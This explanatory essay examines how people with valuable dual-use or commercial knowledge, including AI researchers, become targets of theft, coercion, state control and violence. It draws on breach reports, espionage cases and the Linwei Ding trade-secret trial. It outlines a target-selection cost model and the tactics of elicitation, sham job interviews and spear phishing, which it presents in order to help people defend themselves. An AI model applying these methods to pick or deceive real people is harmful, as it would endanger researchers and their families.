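# Dual-Use Discoveries and the Personal Security of Researchers

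## Dual-use discoveries and the people who hold them

A dual-use discovery is a finding or technique that can be used for both good and serious harm. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, powers electrical plants and was used in the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Governments, journals and universities have long argued over how to fund, publish and guard such work, and they usually treat researchers as a possible source of the harm. Researchers can also be harmed because of what they know. A foreign intelligence service may trick them into revealing it, a criminal may threaten their family, their own government may forbid them to travel, and in rare cases someone tries to kill them.

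This section is about people who hold consequential knowledge, meaning knowledge whose possession or loss would matter to states, large companies or the public. This includes more than dual-use knowledge. For example, a method for making better computer chips is worth stealing whether or not anyone could use it to build a weapon.

### Dual use, research of concern and information hazards

Nearly all science is dual use in a loose sense, so regulators have tried to mark off the part that needs special care. For biology in the United States, the usual term was *dual-use research of concern*. The University of Central Florida's guidance sheet *Category 1* (2025) gives the official definition as life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health,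 agriculture, the environment or national security. The condition about modification excludes results that would need years of further work to become a weapon.

A stricter policy took over in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. It replaces the 2024 policy on research of concern, according to a page of the same title from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. Research meets the definition if it is capable of significant harm to society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. Researchers must judge their own projects and attest to the result in writing. If a project under way may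 meet the definition, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Both definitions also cover only the life sciences. An official label is therefore a poor guide to who is at risk, because a thief could want an algorithm that no regulator has classified.

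The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a broader term, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes detailed data, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas. The idea that fission could power a bomb was hazardous before anyone had a blueprint, because a capable team could work out the details.

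Other fields also produce dual-use discoveries. In virology, scientists have adapted bird flu in the laboratory and revived the 1918 influenza virus. Such work can help others recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also show how to make one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of these experiments, says the new policy bars both. In cryptography, a fast method for factoring very large numbers would be a major mathematical advance, but it would also let its owner read messages encrypted with RSA. In AI, genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text, have designed viruses that infect bacteria. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point to their use against antibiotic resistance. The worry is that similar methods might one day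 design viruses that infect people.

Two further entries in Bostrom's catalogue concern personal security. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea, even one already in print. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. A *knowing-too-much hazard* arises when possessing information makes someone a target. Bostrom's example is the death of Stalin's wife in 1932, apparently by suicide, which officials attributed to appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false certificate later received death sentences in an allegedly unrelated trial. They had made no discovery and had no ability to build anything dangerous. Bostrom's paper establishes that the mechanism exists, but he doesn't estimate how common such harms are, and he warns that large historical episodes have several causes.

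### Why the knowledge sits in people

An attacker who has a full set of published papers on a technique may still need the researcher, because much of what makes a technique work is *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, describes the case of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere still often failed until they had one of the Berkeley students on hand. One of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

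The best-known argument of this kind is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which argues that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on knowledge "embodied in people". According to the paper, if one generation of designers died without training another, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later state would have to reinvent them even if it had the textbooks.

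Part of their evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the fuller account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within about three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000. The physics had been in decent shape from the start, and the staff were needed mainly for metallurgy, explosives, electronics and a great deal of trial and error.

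The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement, because they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and found that he could not. By one interviewee's count, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

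Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, gave Moscow a detailed description of the first plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five years to build its own, even though it had Fuchs himself and about twenty other Los Alamos veterans.

The British result is a problem for a simple version of the argument, because a country that had the people should have been quicker. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that Britain had fewer resources, that other parts of the state would not release skilled staff, and that the veterans had not worked on every part of the project. They knew some useful tricks for handling plutonium but had only a sketchy knowledge of its metallurgy. This explanation seems right, and it limits what an attacker can expect from any one person. Even someone as well placed as Fuchs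 knows only a small part of a project involving thousands of people, but when four people understand a new proof or a new way of training AI models, one of them may know nearly all of it.

There are other reasons for caution. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in stressing their own judgement. Countries that followed the United States seem to have succeeded with their first test explosions, which would be surprising if success depended very strongly on inherited skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis takes the moderate view that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it.

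States do not always look abroad for expertise. After 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile regimes. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that there was no mass exodus and that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories, often for stated civil energy purposes, and then brought them home. There are exceptions, and Dennis cites Iran's apparent use of a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. But if Carrigan's pattern holds more widely, the state most interested in a scientist's skills will often be the scientist's own.

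The value of a person's skill also changes with time. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. The few people who can make a new method work have low *replaceability*, which is how easily a programme or an attacker could get the same knowledge from someone else. Their replaceability rises as the method spreads, until almost anyone can provide that knowledge.

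Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are at the other extreme. Anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model without an apprenticeship, and the copy works as well as the original. A thief needs a researcher only for access to the weights, and a systems administrator may serve just as well. Training a better model still draws on experience of what fails. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still lists tacit experimental understanding among the strengths of human scientists over AI systems, though he also thinks the automation of discovery is ahead of schedule. As machines take over more laboratory work, more of the skill will presumably be stored in files, and access to those files will become more valuable.

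### What an attacker may want

An attacker who wants a secret that the researcher knows will typically resort to *theft*, often by deception and without the victim noticing. If the aim is access to a system, a building or a colleague, a stolen password may be enough. Otherwise, the attacker needs the researcher's cooperation and may turn to *coercion*, threatening the researcher or their family, freedom or reputation. Someone who wants the researcher's skill has to keep the researcher alive, working and within reach. Governments are best placed to do this through *control by the state*, for example with an exit ban, which forbids a person to leave the country. Finally, an attacker may use *violence* to harm a rival's programme by removing the researcher, or to strike at what the researcher stands for. Such motives lie behind the killings of nuclear scientists.

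The pairing is loose. Spies have coerced people for secrets, and a government may imprison a scientist to silence her when it has no use for her skill. Asking about the aim first is still useful, because one job can attract all four.

Ana, a hypothetical researcher, is a mathematician at an AI company. She has used an unreleased model to help find a much faster way to break a common encryption scheme, and three colleagues can follow the argument. Her account has access to the servers that store the model's weights. Her parents live in her country of citizenship, and she has talked about AI on television.

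An intelligence service with years of recorded traffic wants the researcher's method before banks and ministries change their encryption, so it sends a friendly stranger who proposes a joint paper and asks good questions. A criminal gang wants her login, not the mathematics, and has found out that her brother is in debt. Officials in her home country want her to do for them what she did for the company, and they stop her at the airport when she visits her parents. A man who has never heard of the encryption result blames AI companies for the loss of his job. He has seen her on television and is looking for her address.

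Suppose everyone replaces the broken scheme and Ana then publishes. The intelligence service loses most of its interest, except in the old traffic. The gang still wants the login. Her home government now has public proof of her talent, and the man with the grudge may see her on the news again. A measure that removes one motive can leave the others unchanged or strengthen them.

Few people are attractive targets for as many reasons as Ana. Discoverers are most exposed to theft and state control while their result is new and few others understand it. Engineers and technicians have the skill to make a result work in practice, and may keep it long after the idea is public. For one production step in the American weapons plants, for example, no instrument matched the human eye. Evaluators, who test AI models or laboratories for dangerous weaknesses, may have invented nothing, but they keep lists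 of what goes wrong. Bostrom's point about attention applies to them with some force, because the better defenders identify their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

Support staff such as administrators, assistants and IT technicians often have access to the research without understanding it, and an attacker may find them easier to approach because nobody has told them they could be targets. Well-known executives may also understand little of the technical detail, but the public holds them responsible for the whole technology, and strangers recognize them.

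## How a researcher becomes a target

Spies, criminals and hostile governments have limited money and staff, so they have to choose whom to pursue. A state that wants a company's method for making computer chips could approach the chief executive, an engineer on the production line or a researcher who has published on the subject. A rough calculation helps explain why it might pick the engineer, even though hardly anyone outside the company knows her name.

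### A simple model of target selection

Suppose an attacker acts only when

p × V × (1 − r) > C + q × L

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and V is what the knowledge is worth to the attacker. Replaceability, r, runs from 0, when nobody else could supply the knowledge, to 1, when anyone could. C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the attacker would lose if caught, such as agents, money or diplomatic goodwill. The model is only an illustration, and all the numbers in the table are invented.

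| | Famous executive | Little-known engineer with rare know-how | Author of a published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Value of the knowledge (V) | $100 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Replaceability (r) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| **Expected gain** | **$1 million** | **$9.6 million** | **$1 million** |
| Cost of the attempt (C) | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
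| Expected cost of getting caught (q × L) | 20% × $20 million = $4 million | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | 10% × $10 million = $1 million |
| **Total cost** | **$5.5 million** | **$1.5 million** | **$1.5 million** |
| Does the attempt pay? | No | Yes | No |

An executive knows the company's plans, but she has bodyguards, and several deputies know most of what she knows. An engineer has no bodyguards, and almost no one else has the same knowledge. A paper's author would probably be happy to talk, but an attacker can read the paper, so only some tacit knowledge that it leaves out is still worth getting from the author.

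A defender can change most of these terms. Suppose the engineer's employer trains its staff to recognise deceptive approaches, which halves the chance of success. The expected gain falls to $4.8 million, still well above the cost. If the engineer then teaches her skill to two colleagues at her employer's request, her replaceability rises to 0.6 and the gain drops to $2.4 million. The attempt becomes unprofitable only when staff also report odd approaches quickly enough to raise the chance of catching the attacker to 30 per cent, which brings the total cost to $3.5 million.

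The employer has the least influence over V. It can use compartmentation, which limits each person to the part of a secret their work requires, so that nobody can reveal all of it. But then fewer people know each part, which makes each of them harder to replace.

Teaching colleagues a specialised skill protects a researcher better against violence than against theft of the knowledge. If three people have the skill, killing one of them does not stop the programme, but a thief can approach any of the three and needs only one to talk. For theft, replaceability is therefore more useful for predicting which person an attacker will approach than for judging whether anyone is safe.

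The numbers also depend on who is attacking and why. Someone who wants to strike at a symbol of the AI industry has no substitute for a famous executive, and a man who expects to die or go to prison may not care about L at all. A government that pressures its own citizens at home has little to fear from getting caught. Attackers also act on what they believe, so a researcher who knows nothing useful can still become a target if a rumour convinces someone that she does.

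### How attackers find people

An attacker first needs names. Scientific papers list their authors and where they work, and some describe what each author contributed. Conference programmes list when and where each speaker will appear. Professional profiles record past jobs, projects and colleagues. Researchers need to publish this information to find jobs and collaborators, but a stranger can combine it to learn how few people work on a technique.

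Journalists and analysts publish information that can help an attacker choose a target. The menu on the page for *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*, an article on the technology news site The Information, lists company organisation charts and a database named "The Rising Stars of AI Research". Reports of high pay could also interest a kidnapper who has no use for AI. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) repeats a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

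Public sources rarely mention a person's debts, illnesses or family troubles, so an attacker needs private records to learn about them. Three recent thefts and intrusions show where such records are kept.

### What breaches of personal data add

The largest of these breaches hit the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept the files from background checks on government staff and contractors. In 2015 the agency announced two breaches that affected about 22.1 million people in all, according to its *Cybersecurity Resource Center*. The more serious one exposed the background-check records of 21.5 million people, 19.7 million of whom had applied for a check. Most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. Since contractors were among the applicants, the files probably covered many scientists in classified research.

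The forms asked for past addresses and jobs, relatives, acquaintances, and health, criminal and financial history. Some files also held investigators' interview findings, and about 5.6 million included fingerprints. OPM first gave a lower figure for fingerprints, but Schumach (2015) announced in *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* that analysts had found more in archived records.

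Governments ask about debts, addictions and relatives abroad in personnel vetting partly because these can expose a person to pressure. Anyone who steals the answers can use them to apply that pressure. A case study by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, says the vetting files include details of mental health treatment, illegal drug use, alcohol abuse and money trouble. It quotes Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the National Security Agency, who called the material "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". PBS reported that the forms could also expose the foreign relatives of intelligence staff to coercion.

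Honest answers weaken one kind of blackmail, because nobody can threaten to tell an employer about a drinking problem that the employee has already declared. But a blackmailer can still threaten to tell the neighbours, offer to pay off a debt, or send someone to visit a parent in another country. Evan Lesser, who ran a job site for people with security clearances, told PBS that nobody needs such records to blackmail someone, "but it would sure make the job easier". In the model, the files make an attempt easier and more likely to succeed, for millions of people at once.

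Lesser and Brenner described what a spy could do with the files, which is weaker evidence than a known case of blackmail. But the exposure is certain, and it is lasting because people can't change their fingerprints or their relatives. Applicants couldn't have avoided the risk by being careful, because they had to fill in the form to get the job. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) blamed a foreign adversary for the theft but also found it preventable, since OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their own inspector general.

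Private companies now collect similarly personal data about experts. The startup Mercor recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, that collected login details from any system that installed it. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) tells affected experts that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information.

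Mercor and the people suing it describe the damage differently. In its June update, Mercor (2026) says the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but gives no number. It also says that it has no evidence of fraud and that no employee data was involved. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that the company faced at least seven class actions by late April. Plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. On its page *Mercor Data Breach*, Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing, cites reports that the intruders took several terabytes.

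These accounts may be compatible. According to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, one complaint estimates that the breach affected more than 40,000 people in the United States. That is a lot of people, but it would be under 1 per cent of Mercor's experts, which the company could fairly call a small subset. The plaintiffs have an interest in a high estimate, and Mercor has an interest in keeping the number vague.

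A recorded interview can be more useful to an impostor than a Social Security number because it captures a person's face and voice, and often an account of what they know. The trade publication Biometric Update quoted a warning that criminals no longer need to build their own biometric datasets when they can wait for someone else to lose one. An impostor would probably use the recording for *social engineering*, which means getting information or access by deceiving or befriending a person. The target may be someone other than the expert, such as a colleague who trusts the expert's face on a video call.

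AI companies hold records about their own researchers too. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked for the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's business systems. It was working under a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff failed for several days before they tried AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

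Anthropic confirmed an intrusion into a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. In its view, Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

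Both companies had reasons to present the event as they did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies, and Anthropic had just filed to go public. Outside experts did not settle the matter. Inc. Russia reported that Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, called the findings serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. According to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*, security researchers saw a basic failure in suppliers' software rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

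The argument was mostly about national security and the company's secrets, and the absence of source code and weights is reassuring on both. It is less reassuring for the staff, because a salary list roughly ranks the people the employer would least like to lose, and messages about unreleased models can show who works on them. An attacker with the list and the messages would have decent estimates of V and r for each researcher, including engineers who have never appeared in a newspaper.

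### Are AI experts a strategic asset?

Frazier thinks adversaries of the United States probably already keep lists of its leading AI experts. He names five inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips. Companies protect their data and algorithms with cybersecurity, and employees who leak them face penalties under trade secret law. The government defends power plants. He finds no clear strategy for protecting the experts themselves, although they are few and, in his view, have great military value. He proposes measures ranging from sharing information with the FBI to a voluntary scheme modelled on witness protection.

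Frazier's evidence that a few people matter so much comes mainly from the market. Besides the signing bonuses, he cites a startup that raised billions of dollars with little to show publicly beyond a sparse website. His other main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American competitors. About 200 researchers led its work, and the Hoover Institution, a think tank, found that about a quarter of them had spent time at American academic institutions. Frazier infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those 50 or so people and impeding their return to China. He says he does not endorse this.

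The inference is weak. Three quarters of the researchers had no such American experience, so China could evidently produce people with the necessary skills at home. The figures do not show that the other 50 did the hardest parts, or that colleagues could not have replaced them. Two hundred people is also a large number for an attacker to target, though small for a national industry. It is about four times the number of good bomb designers the United States had in the late 1980s.

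A researcher's high pay is also poor evidence of how much an attacker would gain by targeting her. A company may offer her $100 million because she would save it three months in a race with its competitors. If she disappeared, her current employer might lose three months and then carry on. When companies bid for many researchers at once, it suggests that several of them could do the job.

Ideas in AI also spread quickly. Researchers change employers, publish papers and study one another's models. DeepSeek published many of its methods and released model weights, which gave rivals much less reason to pursue the people behind them. An AI researcher's r may start near 0 and approach 1 within months, whereas a bomb designer's skill could stay rare for decades.

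Frazier also acknowledges that nuclear scientists typically work for a state and only on its weapons, while AI experts mostly work for private companies and divide their time between commercial and military products. This lowers the average expert's military value, and a foreign state can often take the easier option of offering the expert a job or buying the product. But private employment leaves many experts without state protection. Frazier points out that the best-known may have bodyguards, while less famous researchers at small companies have none.

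Frazier is therefore more convincing about the lack of protection than about the value of any one person. Some AI researchers fit his description for a while, such as the few who understand an unreleased method, and states sometimes rank scientists by importance, as Israel did with Iran's. Frazier also raises a danger that does not depend on whether a researcher can be replaced. He suggests that after a successful attack on a handful of AI experts, others might hesitate to go to work, leave the field or move to a country that protects them better. An attacker who wanted that result would not need to know which researcher understood the most.

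## Theft of knowledge through the researcher

Most people who want a researcher's knowledge ask for it, pay for it or persuade the researcher to open a file, without ever threatening anyone. Sometimes a researcher takes it unprompted. When an outsider starts the theft, it usually has four stages: first contact, trust-building, a request and extraction.

Take Ana, the mathematician with an unpublished way to break encryption. A stranger writes to praise her last paper. Over two months they exchange useful ideas, and he introduces her to a real professor. Then he asks which step of the older method wasted the most time, and her answer reveals how her own method begins. The praise, the exchange of ideas and the introduction all look like ordinary academic life, so Ana has little chance of suspecting him before he asks that question.

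### Friendly questions and paid advice

*Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin for universities from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes what intelligence officers call *elicitation* as a structured way of collecting specific information from someone who thinks they are having a casual conversation. The warning signs include a contact who asks for more than the professional relationship calls for, wants to move the conversation off official channels, or knows a surprising amount about the target's work. Any one of these can be innocent, since real collaborators often switch to private messaging, but a combination is more suspicious.

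A stranger who approaches a researcher may have gathered information about them first. China's Ministry of State Security recruited one Chinese student before he came to the United States and later had him collect information on American aerospace engineers it might approach. He went to prison. In another case in the bulletin, an aerospace professor in Michigan agreed to supervise a student who said she came from a civilian institution but belonged to a college for Chinese military officers. The professor said the student pressed him for sensitive information, apparently for use in military satellites.

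Professional networking sites make first contact easy. In 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals on LinkedIn over five years. In October 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, told the BBC that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The two figures cover different attackers and websites, so they don't show that approaches doubled. Both also include many people who are not researchers, and neither measures how many people disclosed information.

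A stranger can build trust faster by offering money, for example through an expert network, a company that connects clients with specialists for a fee. These networks have many legitimate customers. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, however, some of them offered employees of US defence contractors paid consultations in the 2023 fiscal year on subjects such as hypersonic missiles, fighter aircraft and cybersecurity. Some sent questions that nobody could have answered without revealing sensitive or export-controlled information. The networks also hide who the final client is, which is useful to a foreign intelligence service. Before revealing anything, an expert can ask who the client is and decline if nobody will say.

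A South Korean consulting firm advertised for American semiconductor experts at $300 or more an hour, for clients it did not name. The bulletin says the firm is a front for the Chinese army but cites only a "subsequent review" as evidence, so the claim depends on the agency's credibility.

### Talent programmes

Governments also use talent programmes to recruit scientists from abroad, offering salaries, research money and housing. A scientist who accepts signs a contract and works in the host country, passing on tacit knowledge by training students. Joining a programme is not in itself illegal under US law. A university can most easily notice a problem when the scientist signs, but only if the scientist discloses the contract.

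The best known of these recruitment programs was China's Thousand Talents Plan. Under it, Wuhan University of Technology offered Charles Lieber, a nanoscientist and former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research. A physics professor at West Virginia University signed a contract for a salary of about $86,000 and subsidies worth roughly $716,000.

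Neither case ended in a conviction for theft. A jury found in 2021 that Lieber had lied to federal authorities about his ties to China and failed to report income. His sentence was the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. The physicist pleaded guilty to fraud because he had asked for leave to look after a newborn child, then spent almost the whole semester in China while his university paid him $20,189. These outcomes prove concealment but are weak evidence that either man passed on secrets. In April 2025 Lieber took a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen, so China now has open access to his expertise.

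Sometimes the researcher makes contact first. One engineer travelled to China to seek talent-programme funding and stressed in his applications that the electronic converters he wanted to develop had uses in radar and missile navigation. In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by going because he worked for an American military company. A court sentenced him to nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice. An employer would rarely see such an application, so it would have to notice the file copying or the undeclared travel.

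### Shared projects, job interviews and email

An attacker who wants files or passwords needs the researcher to run a program or log in to a fake page. The researcher is more likely to do so if given a professional reason.

In January 2021 Google's Threat Analysis Group described a patient campaign against security researchers, the people who look for flaws in software, and attributed it to a North Korean government-backed group. The operators posed as security researchers themselves. They ran a research blog and several Twitter accounts, posted videos of their supposed discoveries, and published guest articles by real researchers who did not know whom they were helping. Then they asked individual researchers to collaborate, and sent those who agreed a software project with malicious code hidden in it. A careful target could have opened the project only on an isolated computer. But other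 researchers' computers were infected when they merely visited the blog, even with an up-to-date browser.

A job interview gives an attacker similar cover. Candidates expect to describe their current work in detail, install unfamiliar meeting software and complete a test, and they have good reason not to tell their employer. The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 had spent months preparing, partly by holding sham job interviews, according to the technology site Futurism's report on the exchange's own investigation. The FBI blamed North Korea. Sham interviews would work as well on an engineer with access to model weights. Candidates can check a recruiter by contacting the company through its public website, and should be wary of anyone who asks them to run a file on a work computer.

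*Spear phishing*, sending a deceptive message written for a particular person, requires little trust-building. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported a campaign against fewer than ten people, who all seemed to have ties to one leading American AI organisation. The sender claimed to have had trouble with an AI tool and asked for help with questions in an attached file. Opening the file could install a program that gave the sender remote control of the computer. Later that year, OpenAI said that a group using the same methods had emailed its employees at their work and personal addresses, and that the company's defences had kept the messages out of their work inboxes.

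Other campaigns are far larger. The bulletin for universities cites a 2018 indictment of nine hackers working for the Mabna Institute, which it describes as sponsored by the Iranian government. They allegedly broke into 8,000 accounts and stole 31.5 terabytes of data from 144 American universities and 176 elsewhere. Attackers who phish thousands of academics can steal whatever they happen to find, but a sender who writes to fewer than ten people has probably chosen each one, much as the model of target selection describes.

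Attackers may also try to reach a researcher through family members. In another indictment, the US Department of Justice alleges that in the summer of 2018 hackers sent more than 10,000 malicious emails to the work and personal addresses of American officials and their advisers, and that some went to officials' spouses. An employer's filters do not protect a spouse's inbox. Both indictments contain allegations, not jury findings.

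### Linwei Ding and other insiders

An *insider*, a person with authorised access who misuses it, does not need to win anyone's trust. Google hired the engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The dates in this table come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). A jury later convicted Ding of the thefts, though it did not have to accept every detail in the indictment to do so.

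| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | Nothing at the time |
| June 2022 | Received emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock | Nothing, because he never reported it |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched his own startup, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing | Learned of it on 29 December |
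| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | Detected the upload and questioned him |
| 4 to 8 December 2023 | Had someone scan his badge at the office while he was away | Found it on camera footage on 29 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had deleted everything | Did not know about the earlier uploads |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing |
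| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Three days later, locked his laptop and found the old uploads |

The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before the flight.

Google restricted the files to people who needed them, monitored data transfers, and compared badge scans with the location of network logins. Ding copied text into a notes application and saved it as new documents, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. The company's logs recorded his uploads, but Google did not discover the first one for 19 months. It looked back that far only after it heard about the pitch in Beijing. If it had searched his history when it caught the December upload, it would have found the earlier ones three weeks sooner.

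Ding offered investors his own expertise as well as the files. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that he told them he was one of ten people able to build such a system. According to a Zhisuan document, the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Ding's claim may have been untrue, but it made sense as a sales pitch, because design documents are worth more when they come with an engineer who has worked on the actual system.

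The reported quantity depends on what is counted. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence. Prosecutors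 had shown that in the autumn of 2023 Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies, but the thefts they had argued at trial were over by spring 2023. They had not told the jury that his download of the same files in December 2023 was a separate theft.

The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The standard range was zero to six months. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the fine at $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.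 In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Other insiders have received similar or longer sentences. An engineer who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them at a Chinese startup got eight months (US Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). A former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft. In a related step in February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned four people and three entities, some of them in Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for acquiring and distributing harmful cyber tools (Arab News, *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*, 2026).

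Theft by a researcher need not involve a foreign country. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before he left, and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one charge, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen and in 2020 sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

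### The recorder behind the television

People discuss some knowledge only in meetings, so it never reaches a file. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes how the company traced it. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded an engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to use it. He had also repeatedly asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI it recorded him returning to check behind the television.

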